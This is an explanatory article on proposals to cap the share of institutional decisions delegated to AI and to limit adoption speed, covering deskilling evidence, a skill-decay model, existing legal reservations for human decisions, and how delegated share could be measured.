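# Caps on delegation to AI and limits on the speed of its adoption

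## What caps and speed limits are meant to protect

Caps on delegation to AI would limit the share of an institution's decisions that an AI system may make. Adoption speed limits would restrict how fast that share may grow. Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision or perform a function that a person used to handle. The case for limiting it starts from the worry that an institution delegating too much or too quickly may lose the people it needs to notice the AI's errors, correct them and take the work back.

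A hypothetical benefits office has 100 case officers, who together decide 60,000 claims a year. In the first year, the office buys an AI system that reads each file and recommends an outcome, but an officer still decides. The recommendations are good, and officers accept nearly all of them. In the third year, the office lets the system decide ordinary claims alone and stops replacing officers who retire. By the eighth year, eight officers remain, and they handle appeals.

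Now suppose that a faulty update makes the system refuse a class of valid claims. The office cannot go back to deciding by hand, because at the old pace of 600 claims an officer, eight people can handle only 4,800 a year, or 8 per cent of the load. It cannot train newcomers quickly either, because they used to learn on the ordinary claims that the system now takes. It cannot credibly threaten to switch the system off, and the vendor knows this. It may not even notice the fault. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseeing an AI system takes expert judgement, so the job usually falls to subject experts or to specialists trained to spot AI failures. In this office, the subject experts were the case officers. Adams-Prassl (2025), in *Should we ban automated decisions?*, lists benefits fraud detection among the areas of public administration where flawed automation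 has already done damage.

The office has lost its oversight capacity, meaning the skilled people, time, information and authority an institution needs to detect AI errors, overrule them and do the work itself. Three kinds of rules might have preserved some of that capacity.

A level cap is an upper limit on how much the office may delegate at any time. A cap of 70 per cent of claims would leave 18,000 a year for people to decide, which is work for 30 officers. A rate limit is an upper limit on how much delegation may grow in a given period. At ten percentage points a year, the office would need seven years to reach 70 per cent, and could then keep going. A staffing floor is the minimum number of qualified people who must be present, such as 30 officers, whatever the system can do. Unlike the cap, the floor doesn't guarantee those officers any claims to decide, and if the system settles them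 all, the officers will forget how to do the work. The cap and the rate limit also depend on someone being able to measure the delegated share, meaning the fraction of a defined set of decisions that AI settles. Measuring it by number of claims can give a very different result from measuring it by the money or hardship at stake.

### The ironies of automation

Long before anyone delegated decisions to AI, engineers faced the problem of experts losing skills through disuse. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on the control of industrial processes, Bainbridge (1983) concluded that the human operator may matter more as the control system grows more advanced. Once a plant runs automatically, the operator watches it and takes over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that taking over requires manual skill to stabilise the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. Physical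 skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner, making the process swing back and forth around the target instead of bringing it to a new level with a few smooth actions.

This problem gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable, because a backup who steps in only once every three years gets almost no practice. The failures that remain are also likely to be the hard ones. In a passage that the aviation site Inner Airmanship (2018) reproduces, Bainbridge remarked that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) raises the further difficulty that, in a second generation of staff, some of the people who monitor a system may never have done the work by hand. The eight remaining officers in the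 benefits office once decided ordinary claims, but their successors will not have done so.

Bainbridge wrote about people who steer physical processes, whereas a case officer's skill lies in reading files and applying law. Whether that kind of judgement fades as fast is an empirical question, but *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) raises the same concern, describing it as a central dilemma that using AI systems may undermine the expertise needed to oversee them. Practitioners tend to plan around confidence in the system instead. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one practitioner, speaking of the energy industry, expected to "incrementally release the human" as that confidence builds up. But people can gradually lose the ability to work without the system even as their confidence in it rises for years, and a plan that tracks only confidence will miss that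 loss.

Overseers may be able to detect errors in work they could not do themselves, but correcting those errors is harder without people who can do the work. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points to courts, which review decisions of expert agencies without fully understanding the context. Courts can ask for reasons and check that the agency followed its procedure, and the paper suggests that people could review AI systems in the same way. But a court that finds an agency's reasons inadequate will often send the matter back for somebody to decide again, and the office with eight officers has hardly anybody to send it to.

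### Losing influence without a failure

Bainbridge's backup matters when the machine breaks down. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state while AI systems keep working. This could happen through small steps, with no system seizing power and each system doing roughly what its users asked.

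Kulveit and colleagues argue that large social systems serve human interests fairly well at present for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labour and thought, which limits how far they can neglect the people who supply them. AI that replaces this labour removes the dependence and, with it, much of people's power to steer. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did. The harm then spreads, because economic power buys political influence, which in turn shapes the economy. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

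Competition drives the process, because a firm that insists on strict human oversight falls behind one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment," in which firms and workers stop investing in a human skill once the task looks likely to be automated. This makes automation even more likely. A benefits office could therefore lose its trainees before the system meant to replace them works.

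In that office, a government that wants to turn away more claimants needs case officers to do it, and they can object, delay or go to the press. It would not face this resistance if an AI system decided the claims. Keeping thirty officers in practice on old files would answer Bainbridge's concern, since they could take over in an emergency. It would do little about the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because the government could still run the office day to day without them. A cap meant to address that second concern has to keep people making real decisions, and probably a good many of them.

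The argument relies on a series of plausible mechanisms, with no measurement of how far any of them has gone. Competition may be its weakest point when applied to public bodies. A benefits office can't lose claimants to a rival, so the pressure on it comes from budgets, and a legislature can relieve that pressure. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that states also compete with each other.

To prevent excessive AI influence, they propose regulation that mandates human oversight for critical decisions, limits AI autonomy in specific domains, and restricts AI ownership of assets or participation in markets. They don't name the domains or give any thresholds. They also propose progressive taxation of AI-generated revenue, partly to subsidise human participation in key sectors, and cultural norms that favour human agency. Elsewhere they suggest measuring delegation by tracking the fraction of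 major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, but they don't propose a cap on that fraction.

Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that limits on AI influence are weak measures. Limits sacrifice value, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get round them. Countries that hold back may also lose ground to those that do not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps, though perhaps important ones, and state in their summary that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment.

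### Who has proposed a limit

Detailed proposals for a numerical cap on delegation or a legal limit on the speed of adoption are hard to find. Most existing rules and bills reserve certain kinds of decisions for people but set no numerical limit on delegation overall.

Administrative lawyers have developed this approach furthest, under the name "reserve of humanity". Ponce Solé, in *Some Considerations on the Relationship Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as barring AI from making discretionary decisions alone in certain areas, for legal rather than technical reasons. Discretion is the freedom a statute gives an official to choose between lawful outcomes. He argues that a rule-based program would fix in advance a choice that an official is supposed to make case by case. He also argues that statistical systems lack empathy and cannot form hypotheses to explain what they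 observe, and that the person affected has a right to be heard. Progress in AI can weaken the claims about empathy and hypotheses, which he made while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, but the right to a hearing does not depend on what machines can do.

German law comes closest to the idea. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedures Act permits a fully automated decision only where a law allows it and the case involves neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation. Catalan law limits automation to acts that officials can program using objective criteria. Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and cases authorised by legislation. Covilla (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, thinks a full ban goes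 too far, because some discretion consists largely of spotting correlations, such as deciding which fruit vendors to inspect. Machine learning could do that work if duties of care, reason-giving and judicial review still applied.

Reserving discretionary decisions for people does not fully protect an office's capacity for oversight. Many benefit claims depend only on age, residence and income, and require no discretion. An office could automate all of these claims, keep every reserved decision with its staff, and still lose most of that staff, along with the routine cases on which new officers learn to handle difficult ones.

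American policy briefly addressed staff capacity in benefits programmes directly. As Covilla recounts, President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 encouraged a plan to promote processes that "retain appropriate levels of discretion of expert agency staff". The order did not specify a level, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires something close to oversight capacity, but does not require humans to keep a share of the work. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), article 14 of the act requires that a person be able to override a high-risk system, a standard that regulators can hardly verify. The EU has postponed the obligations for most high-risk uses, including credit and employment decisions, to December 2027.

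The same pattern recurs in employment. Heise online's *Labor Law* reports that a European Parliament committee voted 41 to 6 for recommendations under which people would always decide on hiring, dismissal, contract extensions, pay changes and discipline. The No Robot Bosses Act, which US senators introduced in July 2026, would stop employers from relying "predominantly" on automated systems for consequential employment decisions, according to Biometric Update's *US senators target AI, biometric surveillance in the workplace*. "Predominantly" refers to the machine's weight in each decision, not the share of decisions it makes, and has no numerical threshold. California's SB 947 would require a human reviewer to evaluate the evidence independently before a dismissal. The state senate passed it 29 to 9, and Mondaq's *Can AI Fire Your Employees?* described it in June 2026 as still before the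 Assembly.

The phrase "human quota" gained currency in October 2025, when the advisory firm Gartner predicted that by 2032 at least 30 per cent of the world's top economies would require "certified human quotas". SBAM's *Will Human Quotas be the Next Frontier in Workforce Diversity?* (2025), from a Michigan small-business association, explains these as a set percentage of human involvement in automated work. Gartner was making a forecast, not proposing a law. Ania Krasniewska of Gartner, quoted in HRreview's *Ania Krasniewska on Human Quotas*, expected legislators rather than employers to bring the change about. The trade newsletter HR 411's *Should HR Start Implementing Human Quotas?* suggests that personnel departments could set human-to-AI staffing ratios for areas such as customer service or data processing, but concedes that the right amount of human involvement is not always clear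 and that overloaded managers can start approving outcomes without checking them.

California's SB 1446, a failed 2024 bill, would have set numerical limits on self-checkout. It would have imposed staffing ratios in certain shops, a limit on the items a customer could scan and a required number of staffed lanes. Lanes and items are easier to count than decisions. CalChamber's *Labor and Technology*, published by a business lobby that opposed the bill, argues that it was really about staffing and the adoption of technology, despite what its supporters said about theft.

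*HAIF* (2026), a framework for organisations whose teams mix people and AI agents, proposes a measure similar to a cap. For every type of task that a team delegates beyond simple assistance, it schedules periodic rounds in which people do the work without AI. These rounds directly target practice, which a percentage cap does only incidentally. AI companies have committed to little. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) finds it unclear which consequential decisions they would reserve for humans no matter how capable their agents become. It also notes that Anthropic is considering mandatory human approval for certain decisions in AI research but has not said which.

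There is even less on speed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a mathematical case for capping how much a technology may scale up per unit of time, but no draft statute. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require employers to report each year which tasks AI performs and how many jobs it has displaced. The bill sets no limit (National Law Review, *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System*, 2026), but a regulator who wanted to set one would need such records.

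### Slowing adoption and slowing development

Limits on adoption restrict what institutions do with AI systems, including systems that have been on sale for years, while limits on development restrict how fast companies build more capable ones. The essay that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published on 12 September 2026 is about development. IT Brew's *The industry wants AI to slow down* reports that he called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress, to gain time for work on alignment.

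If all training of new models stopped, the benefits office could still hand over all its claims to the model it already has, because that model is good enough. A halt might even speed up the handover. Emilie Schario of the software company Anaconda told IT Brew that any form of slowdown would give organisations that are behind on adopting AI a chance to catch up.

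## Human oversight capacity and how it is lost

Oversight capacity has several parts, and an institution can lose one while keeping the others. In the benefits office, officers must be able to decide a claim from the file themselves. They must also be able to judge the system's output, such as by knowing which kinds of claims it tends to get wrong. They need enough time for each case, information to check the output against (the whole file, not only a score), and the authority to overrule the system without suffering for it at their next appraisal. The office also needs trainees who will be able to do all this when the present officers retire.

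Suppose the office still has an officer sign every decision but cuts its officers from 100 to 20. Each officer used to decide 600 claims in a working year of 1,600 hours, which allowed two hours and 40 minutes per claim. Each now has 3,000 claims a year, which allows 32 minutes per claim. The officers know the law as well as before, can read the files, and may overrule any recommendation, but they will miss an error that takes an hour of reading to find. If the office then hired 80 people who had never decided a claim by hand, there would be enough time, but most of the staff would lack the skill.

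In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a Google DeepMind framework, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero treat the time problem as one of span of control, the management term for how many workers one manager can handle. They ask how many AI agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or an unacceptable error rate. They give no number and expect the answer to vary with the domain and the stakes. They also warn that overseers who receive too many verification requests will start approving them by habit.

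Keeping experts may not be enough, either. Yao (2026) argues in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* that an institution could lose something even if its AI system carried out every specified task flawlessly. Claimants and caseworkers might no longer be able to say why a rule exists, ask for reasons or get a practice changed, even though specialists keep their skill and a formal appeal route stays open. The argument is conceptual and isn't based on measurements. If it is right, keeping 30 officers in practice would not address this concern, just as it would not address the one about gradual disempowerment.

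### Evidence from colonoscopy

There is little direct evidence that professionals lose skill by working with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found such evidence in only one study, from Poland. That study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), looked at doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. The usual measure of their performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

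Late in 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks suspected polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. It was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unassisted examinations from the three months before installation with those from the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before installation and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

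A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes that winter. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists time trends, season and a different mix of patients as possible influences. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, but more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 per cent lower. They did not adjust for workload. The doctors performed 795 examinations in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, counting the 734 with AI, so their caseload rose by about three quarters. Busier doctors may look less carefully. Advanced adenomas, which matter most for cancer, hardly changed, at 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after.

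Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost the ability to recognise an adenoma. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the Polish study under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a job less when a tool reliably does it, and turn their attention elsewhere. They consider this unsafe only where an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. They therefore want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately and to schedule periods of work with the system off. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov point to eye-tracking research in which endoscopists moved their eyes over less of the bowel wall when AI was on. They suspect that doctors start looking for the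 system's markings instead of polyps. In a reply printed alongside the letter from van de Sande and colleagues, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their Polish study hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Among the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 with it and 27.2 after its removal. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it went from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 and then 36.3. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its starting rate. Six doctors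 ended with a lower rate than they began with, five with a higher one and two with about the same.

This is less reassuring than it looks. For the experienced group, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall of about five percentage points, close to the six-point fall in the Polish study, although the two teams measured different things. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. There was no control group, and the less experienced doctors kept gaining experience throughout, which could hide a loss of skill.

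The two results may also be compatible. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days but still used it on others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, officers at the benefits office would recover with practice, but their unaided work would still be at its worst on the first morning of an outage, when the office most depends on it.

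Some evidence suggests that AI helps people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported better quality measures in the later colonoscopies of doctors who had trained with AI, but it covered only six endoscopists. A three-year observational study by Okumura and colleagues found that unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced, and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues object that three years of ordinary experience could have produced the same improvement. The weaker doctors in Okumura's study showed no such gain.

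### Pilots and students

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites evidence from education and aviation. It reports that Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave one group of students unrestricted access to GPT-4 in four 90-minute sessions. These students then scored 17 per cent lower than a control group on an exam taken without GPT-4. Another group used a version that gave hints but no answers, and they did not score lower than the control group.

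The control group makes this study's design stronger than the Polish study's. But students still learning a subject have little skill to lose, and the exam mainly measured what they had failed to learn. The result is therefore most relevant to the supply of trainees. It also suggests that the damage depends on what the AI provides. A trainee officer who gets a finished decision is in a similar position to the first group, and one who gets a hint about which rule to read is in a similar position to the second.

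Pilots are a closer comparison for the benefits office's experienced staff. Park and colleagues report that Casner and Schooler (2014) tested airline pilots in simulators and found that 38 per cent failed basic situational-awareness tasks, such as keeping track of what the aircraft was doing, after careers flown largely on autopilot. Park and colleagues also report that the pilots' motor skills had lasted much better than their cognitive ones. That would be worrying for benefits officers, whose work is entirely cognitive. But the evidence on motor skills is mixed. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), which the Polish team cites, attributes a loss of fine manual flying skill to automation. Regulators already recommend that pilots practise flying by hand.

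All of these tests measure skill in the task itself. There is less evidence on whether people lose skill in judging a machine's output. Park and colleagues cite a study in which 42 per cent of non-expert physicians accepted incorrect AI diagnoses. This shows that people can be poor judges of AI, but not that their judgment has declined.

### A model of practice and forgetting

Park and colleagues turn the idea that unused skill fades into an equation:

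dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence. D is the fraction of tasks that people delegate to AI, and dH/dt is the rate at which capability changes. The term before the minus sign describes learning, with rate α. The factor (1 − D) is the share of the work that people still do, so learning stops when they delegate everything. The factor (H + ε) makes learning easier for those who already know something, and ε, which Park and colleagues set at 0.01, lets complete beginners learn a little. The factor (1 − H) slows learning near mastery. The last term, βHD, describes forgetting, which increases with the forgetting rate β, current capability H and delegation D.

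Now leave out the small ε and suppose that an institution holds D at a fixed level. Capability settles where learning and forgetting balance:

αH(1 − H)(1 − D) = βHD

Dividing both sides by αH(1 − D) leaves 1 − H = (β/α) · D/(1 − D). The steady state is therefore

H* = 1 − (β/α) · D/(1 − D)

This formula does not depend on how quickly D rose. An office that moves to full delegation over 20 years ends up with the same capability as one that does so in two, only later. In the model, this is the reason to cap the level of delegation.

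Rearranging the formula gives the highest level of delegation that keeps capability at a chosen H:

D = α(1 − H) / (α(1 − H) + β)

Park and colleagues use school test scores to estimate α at 0.013 and β at 0.004. With these values, keeping H at 0.8 caps D at 0.0026/0.0066, or about 39 per cent. Park and colleagues do not calculate this cap, and it would be unwise to write it into a rule. Their 95 per cent confidence interval for α runs from 0.008 to 0.038, which puts the cap anywhere between 29 and 66 per cent if β is unchanged. The cap also depends on the target, falling to 25 per cent for an H of 0.9 and rising to 62 per cent for an H of 0.5.

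On the model's central estimates, the benefits office's cap of 70 per cent would leave capability at 0.28, but the result ranges from zero at the bottom of the interval for α to 0.75 at the top. The model is therefore a reason to care about the level of delegation, but it is too imprecise to determine where a cap should be set. If the schooling estimates measure time in years, capability would also take roughly a century to move halfway from 1 to its steady state of 0.8, far longer than any office plans for.

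The estimates rest on little evidence. For the schooling figures, Park and colleagues used 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. They took each country's internet adoption as a proxy for delegation and did not measure how much mathematics pupils delegated to machines. Scores fell more in highly connected countries such as Finland and Sweden than in Indonesia or Turkey, but those countries differ in many other ways, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot establish a cause. They also say that their equation fits better than its rivals after accounting for the number of parameters, because it needs three where a set of exponential curves needs 16. But their count omits the starting value for each of the 15 countries' curves. If these were included, the equation would rank below both the exponential curves and straight lines under the usual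 penalty for extra parameters.

The figures for doctors, pilots and students have even less support. For each group, Park and colleagues took one observed decline and chose the β that reproduces it, so the model would have fitted any decline. They treat 38 per cent of pilots failing a test as a 38 per cent loss of capability, although many pilots could fail after only a slight loss of skill. They also compare forgetting rates per month, per week and per session as if the units were the same.

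### A threshold, and one day a week without AI

Park and colleagues make two claims that would matter to anyone designing a cap. The first is that human capability collapses once AI reaches about 85 per cent of expert performance. This claim depends on a second equation, in which people delegate more as the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own and as others around them delegate. In simulations with 100 workers, average human capability stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, but drops to 0.59 when K is 0.85 and to 0.16 when K is 0.90. From benchmark scores, they estimate K at 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 two years later, so on their reading several professions have been past the threshold for years.

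With the two equations alone, a population that does all its own work stays stable until K reaches 1. The break at 0.85 appears only when Park and colleagues add random variation between workers, and they describe this threshold as hypothetical and not yet observed. A benchmark ratio is also a poor guide to how much of a profession's work AI can do. And K affects people's skill only by leading them to delegate more, so a cap that works removes that effect. The threshold therefore supports having a cap when AI is very good, but it doesn't help in choosing the cap's level.

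Park and colleagues also describe dependence as practically irreversible. They say that a population starting from zero, with all AI removed, would need about 2,000 time units to regain half its capability. Solving their equation with their own values (α = 0.05, ε = 0.01) gives about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. In a sensitivity test in the same paper, recovery takes 77.8 units, less than half the length of their simulations. In their model, people fail to recover mainly because a better AI remains available and they keep using it.

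*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu 2026) uses a very similar equation but assumes that practice does disproportionately less good once skill has become scarce, because the mentors and routines that made it useful have gone too. This assumption creates a trap. Beyond a certain point, restoring the old level of delegation no longer brings the skill back, and the institution has to retrain people to rebuild it. Without the assumption, the two equations match apart from ε, and skill returns by itself once people take back enough of the work. Battu acknowledges that the trap depends on this assumption and has not fitted the model to data. The colonoscopy and classroom studies cannot settle whether the assumption holds, since nobody in them came close to losing a skill altogether. It seems more plausible for offices than for individuals, because an office whose last experienced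 officer has retired has nobody to teach the next one, while a doctor out of practice still has her training.

The second claim is that mandatory practice brings large gains. In the simulations, with K at 0.90, requiring people to do 20 per cent of their tasks without AI leaves their capability at 0.305 instead of 0.159. Park and colleagues present this as one AI-free day a week preserving 92 per cent more capability. But the workers started at about 0.8, so they still lose more than 60 per cent of their capability and end well below the 0.5 that Park and colleagues mark as resilient. Reaching 0.528 takes two AI-free days a week. The outcome is worse under the schooling estimates, where the steady-state formula gives a capability of zero if 80 per cent of the work is permanently delegated.

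The direction of the result is believable, since practice helps people keep a skill. The estimated size of the benefit depends on rates that nobody has measured in an office. A better study would randomly assign teams to different amounts of work without AI and test their skills a year later.

### Assigning work to keep people skilled

Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar without a fixed quota. They suggest that their framework, which is meant to divide tasks between AI agents and people, should occasionally give people tasks that an AI system would otherwise have done, purely to maintain their skill. They accept that this is less efficient, but fear that people would otherwise be able to delegate a task without being able to judge the result. They also suggest keeping experts mentally engaged by asking them to explain their judgements in writing, or to describe in advance how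 a decision might go wrong.

The proposal is tentative, as Tomašev and colleagues don't say how many tasks people need and report no trial. An institution would also have to choose the tasks carefully. If the benefits office gave its officers only the simplest claims, they would stay busy without getting better at spotting difficult errors. And if an AI system chose the tasks, the office would depend on that system to identify what its officers were forgetting.

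Tomašev and colleagues also worry about apprenticeships, because institutions are likely to give AI the small, repetitive tasks on which juniors learn, as the benefits office did with its ordinary claims. They think just watching the AI work would be too passive, and want a system that tracks what each junior can do and assigns tasks slightly beyond it. The AI would help at first, perhaps with a template, and withdraw that help as the junior improved. The results for students who received only hints from GPT-4 give this idea some support.

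Training new officers may take far fewer cases than keeping a full staff practised. Suppose the benefits office wants to keep 30 officers, each of whom stays for 30 years, so that one retires every year. If a new officer needs three years on ordinary claims, the office has three trainees at any time. Each trainee handles 600 claims a year, so together they need 1,800, or 3 per cent of the total. Keeping all 30 officers fully occupied takes 30 per cent. A percentage cap could therefore leave plenty of work for people but deprive trainees of the ordinary claims they need, if the office gave all of those to the machine and kept only the hard ones. A rule aimed at training would have to reserve a small number of suitable claims.

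Institutions have reasons not to do this voluntarily. In Battu's model, whoever adopts AI gets the immediate gain in output, while others bear part of the later loss of skill, so adoption goes further than is good for society. An employer that spends three years training an officer may also lose her to another agency. Both problems are reasons for a rule or a subsidy, and they apply to practice and training as much as to a cap.

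But the harmful result Battu describes depends on AI replacing the work of searching and diagnosing. It reverses if the AI leads people to do more of that work, for instance by asking for their diagnosis before revealing its own, so Battu does not conclude that people should use less AI. Officers who had to decide each claim before seeing the system's answer would stay in practice, however much they used the system, but they would take about as long over each claim as they did before the office bought it.

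## Measuring the share of decisions delegated to AI

To cap the share of decisions delegated to AI, a regulator must define what counts as one decision, which decisions to include in the total, and when AI has settled one. It must also choose whether to calculate the share for an office, a firm or a whole sector. An office whose officers decide each claim before they see the system's answer uses AI on every claim but may still have delegated none of them. The regulator's definition would have to distinguish this office from one where officers see the answer first and nearly always accept it.

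### One caseload and four answers

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims in a year. Its AI system settles 9,900 of them, worth €1,000 each, and people settle the other 100, worth €1 million each. The delegated share is 99 per cent by number of claims but 9 per cent by value, because the system settled €9.9 million out of €109.9 million.

A third measure is the share of working time that the system replaces. If a small claim used to take two hours and 40 minutes and a large one takes a 40-hour week, the system does work that would have taken people 26,400 hours, while people still work 4,000 hours. The system's share is then 87 per cent.

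If the system also chose which 100 claims went to a person, it influenced all 10,000, because a complicated claim that it mistook for a routine one would never have reached a specialist. But sorting a claim is a weaker influence than deciding it, so 100 per cent is an upper limit on the share delegated.

| Measure | AI's share in the example | What it misses | How the insurer could lower it on paper |
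|---|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 99% | Differences in stakes and difficulty | Log one large claim as many decisions, or many small claims as one |
| Value | 9% | Hardship over small sums, and the loss of practice on ordinary cases | Record the full cost of the claims people settle, but only the first payment on the others |
| Hours of work replaced | 87% | Quick decisions with large consequences | Overstate how long people need for their own claims |
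| Influence on the outcome | Up to 100% | Slow changes in how staff think about cases | Test influence only on easy claims, where people and the system agree anyway |

Under a 70 per cent cap, the insurer would be over the limit by number and by hours, but far below it by value. The right measure depends on the cap's purpose. People keep a skill by using it, so a cap meant to preserve practice should count hours or cases. A cap meant to limit the damage from a single faulty update should weigh the stakes, although money is a poor guide to them when €1,000 is a month's rent for one claimant and a trivial sum for another. If the concern is that people gradually lose their say over outcomes, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, the cap has to be based on influence, which is the hardest of the four to measure.

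Counting decisions is the easiest measure to manipulate. Suppose an insurer's AI system decides 9,900 small claims and its staff decide 100 large ones, so the AI's share is 99 per cent. If the insurer logs each large claim as 43 separate decisions (one on liability, one on each item of damage and so on), its staff now make 4,300 decisions and the AI's share falls to 69.7 per cent. If instead the system approves small claims in batches of 100 and the insurer logs each batch as one decision, the system makes only 99 decisions and its share falls to just under half. Nobody's work has changed in either case. A regulator could prevent this by tying a decision to an event that the insurer can't easily redefine, such as the letter that tells a claimant the outcome.

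AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many small steps, often produce no such event. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The company analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of these counted, the human share of decisions at Anthropic would be almost nil, even if people chose every research project. Most were presumably trivial, but excluding them would also require a definition of "trivial".

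Small actions can also add up. An agent that answers a thousand unimportant emails may have taken over a person's correspondence, even if no single reply mattered much. *The Interposition Problem*, a user's post on the European Commission's Futurium discussion forum, proposes that companies deploying AI agents report an index of how far they have displaced people's own decisions over the agents' whole history of use. The proposal is not a Commission position. It claims to specify the requirement precisely enough for drafting a standard, but it gives no formula for the index.

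### The denominator and the unit

AI's share of the work depends on the total used, even when the count of what AI does is accurate. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Claude writes over 80 per cent of the company's production code, and over 90 per cent of its code when scripts and experimental code are included. Neither figure measures the share of decisions delegated to AI, because people at Anthropic still review code, and that review has become the new bottleneck.

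The measured share also depends on the source of the records. In an Anthropic report on how people use Claude, just over half of the conversations in its chat application involved people working on tasks with the model, whereas the main use in traffic from customers' own software was handing over whole tasks. A regulator who surveyed office workers about their chats would miss much of the delegation in their company's computer systems.

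A denominator also becomes outdated. AI systems do things that nobody did before, such as checking every claimant's income every night, and if these checks count, the delegated share rises even though people have given nothing up. Delegation as defined here covers only what people used to do, which would exclude the checks, but a list of those tasks describes less of the institution each year. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs into this problem with its list of more than 60 tasks in AI research. Some tasks may disappear, such as writing memos to summarise findings for colleagues, because AI systems may have other ways of passing findings on.

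A measure of delegation must also specify whose decisions to add up. Consider a benefits agency with ten offices of equal size. If every office delegates 70 per cent of its claims and keeps enough officers to decide the rest, the agency's share is 70 per cent. The share is the same if seven offices delegate everything and have no officers left, while three delegate nothing. The difference may not matter if officers in the three offices could take over files from the other seven, but it matters a great deal if each office applies different local rules. For a cap that protects the ability to take work back, the sensible unit is the largest group within which staff can stand in for one another. A sector-wide share is mostly useful as a statistic, since no single firm controls it and a regulator would have trouble establishing which firm had broken the limit.

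### Hiring filters

An example from recruitment shows how much the measured share depends on these definitions. Chief Talent Officer, a trade publication for personnel executives, describes a vacancy with 600 applicants. A screening tool ranks them and removes 450 from the hiring manager's queue. The manager reads the remaining 150 applications, interviews eight people and makes one offer.

If a hiring tool rejects 450 of 600 applicants and a manager chooses from the other 150, the delegated share depends on what counts as a decision. Counting only the choice of whom to hire gives a share of zero, because a person made it. If each applicant's rejection or progress counts as a decision, the tool made 450 of the 600 decisions, or 75 per cent. The second count is better for a regulator, because each rejection affects an applicant. It still understates the tool's role if the manager reads the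 other 150 applications in the order the tool ranked them.

The filter's mistakes are hard to see from inside the firm because nobody reviews the applications it rejects. An employer could estimate how many there are by picking 50 of the 450 rejected applications at random and mixing them into the manager's pile without telling her which they were. If she wanted to interview none of the 50, the filter was probably saving her time and changing little. If she wanted to interview three, that would suggest about 27 such people among all 450, more than three times the number she met, and the filter would be deciding much of who got a chance at the job.

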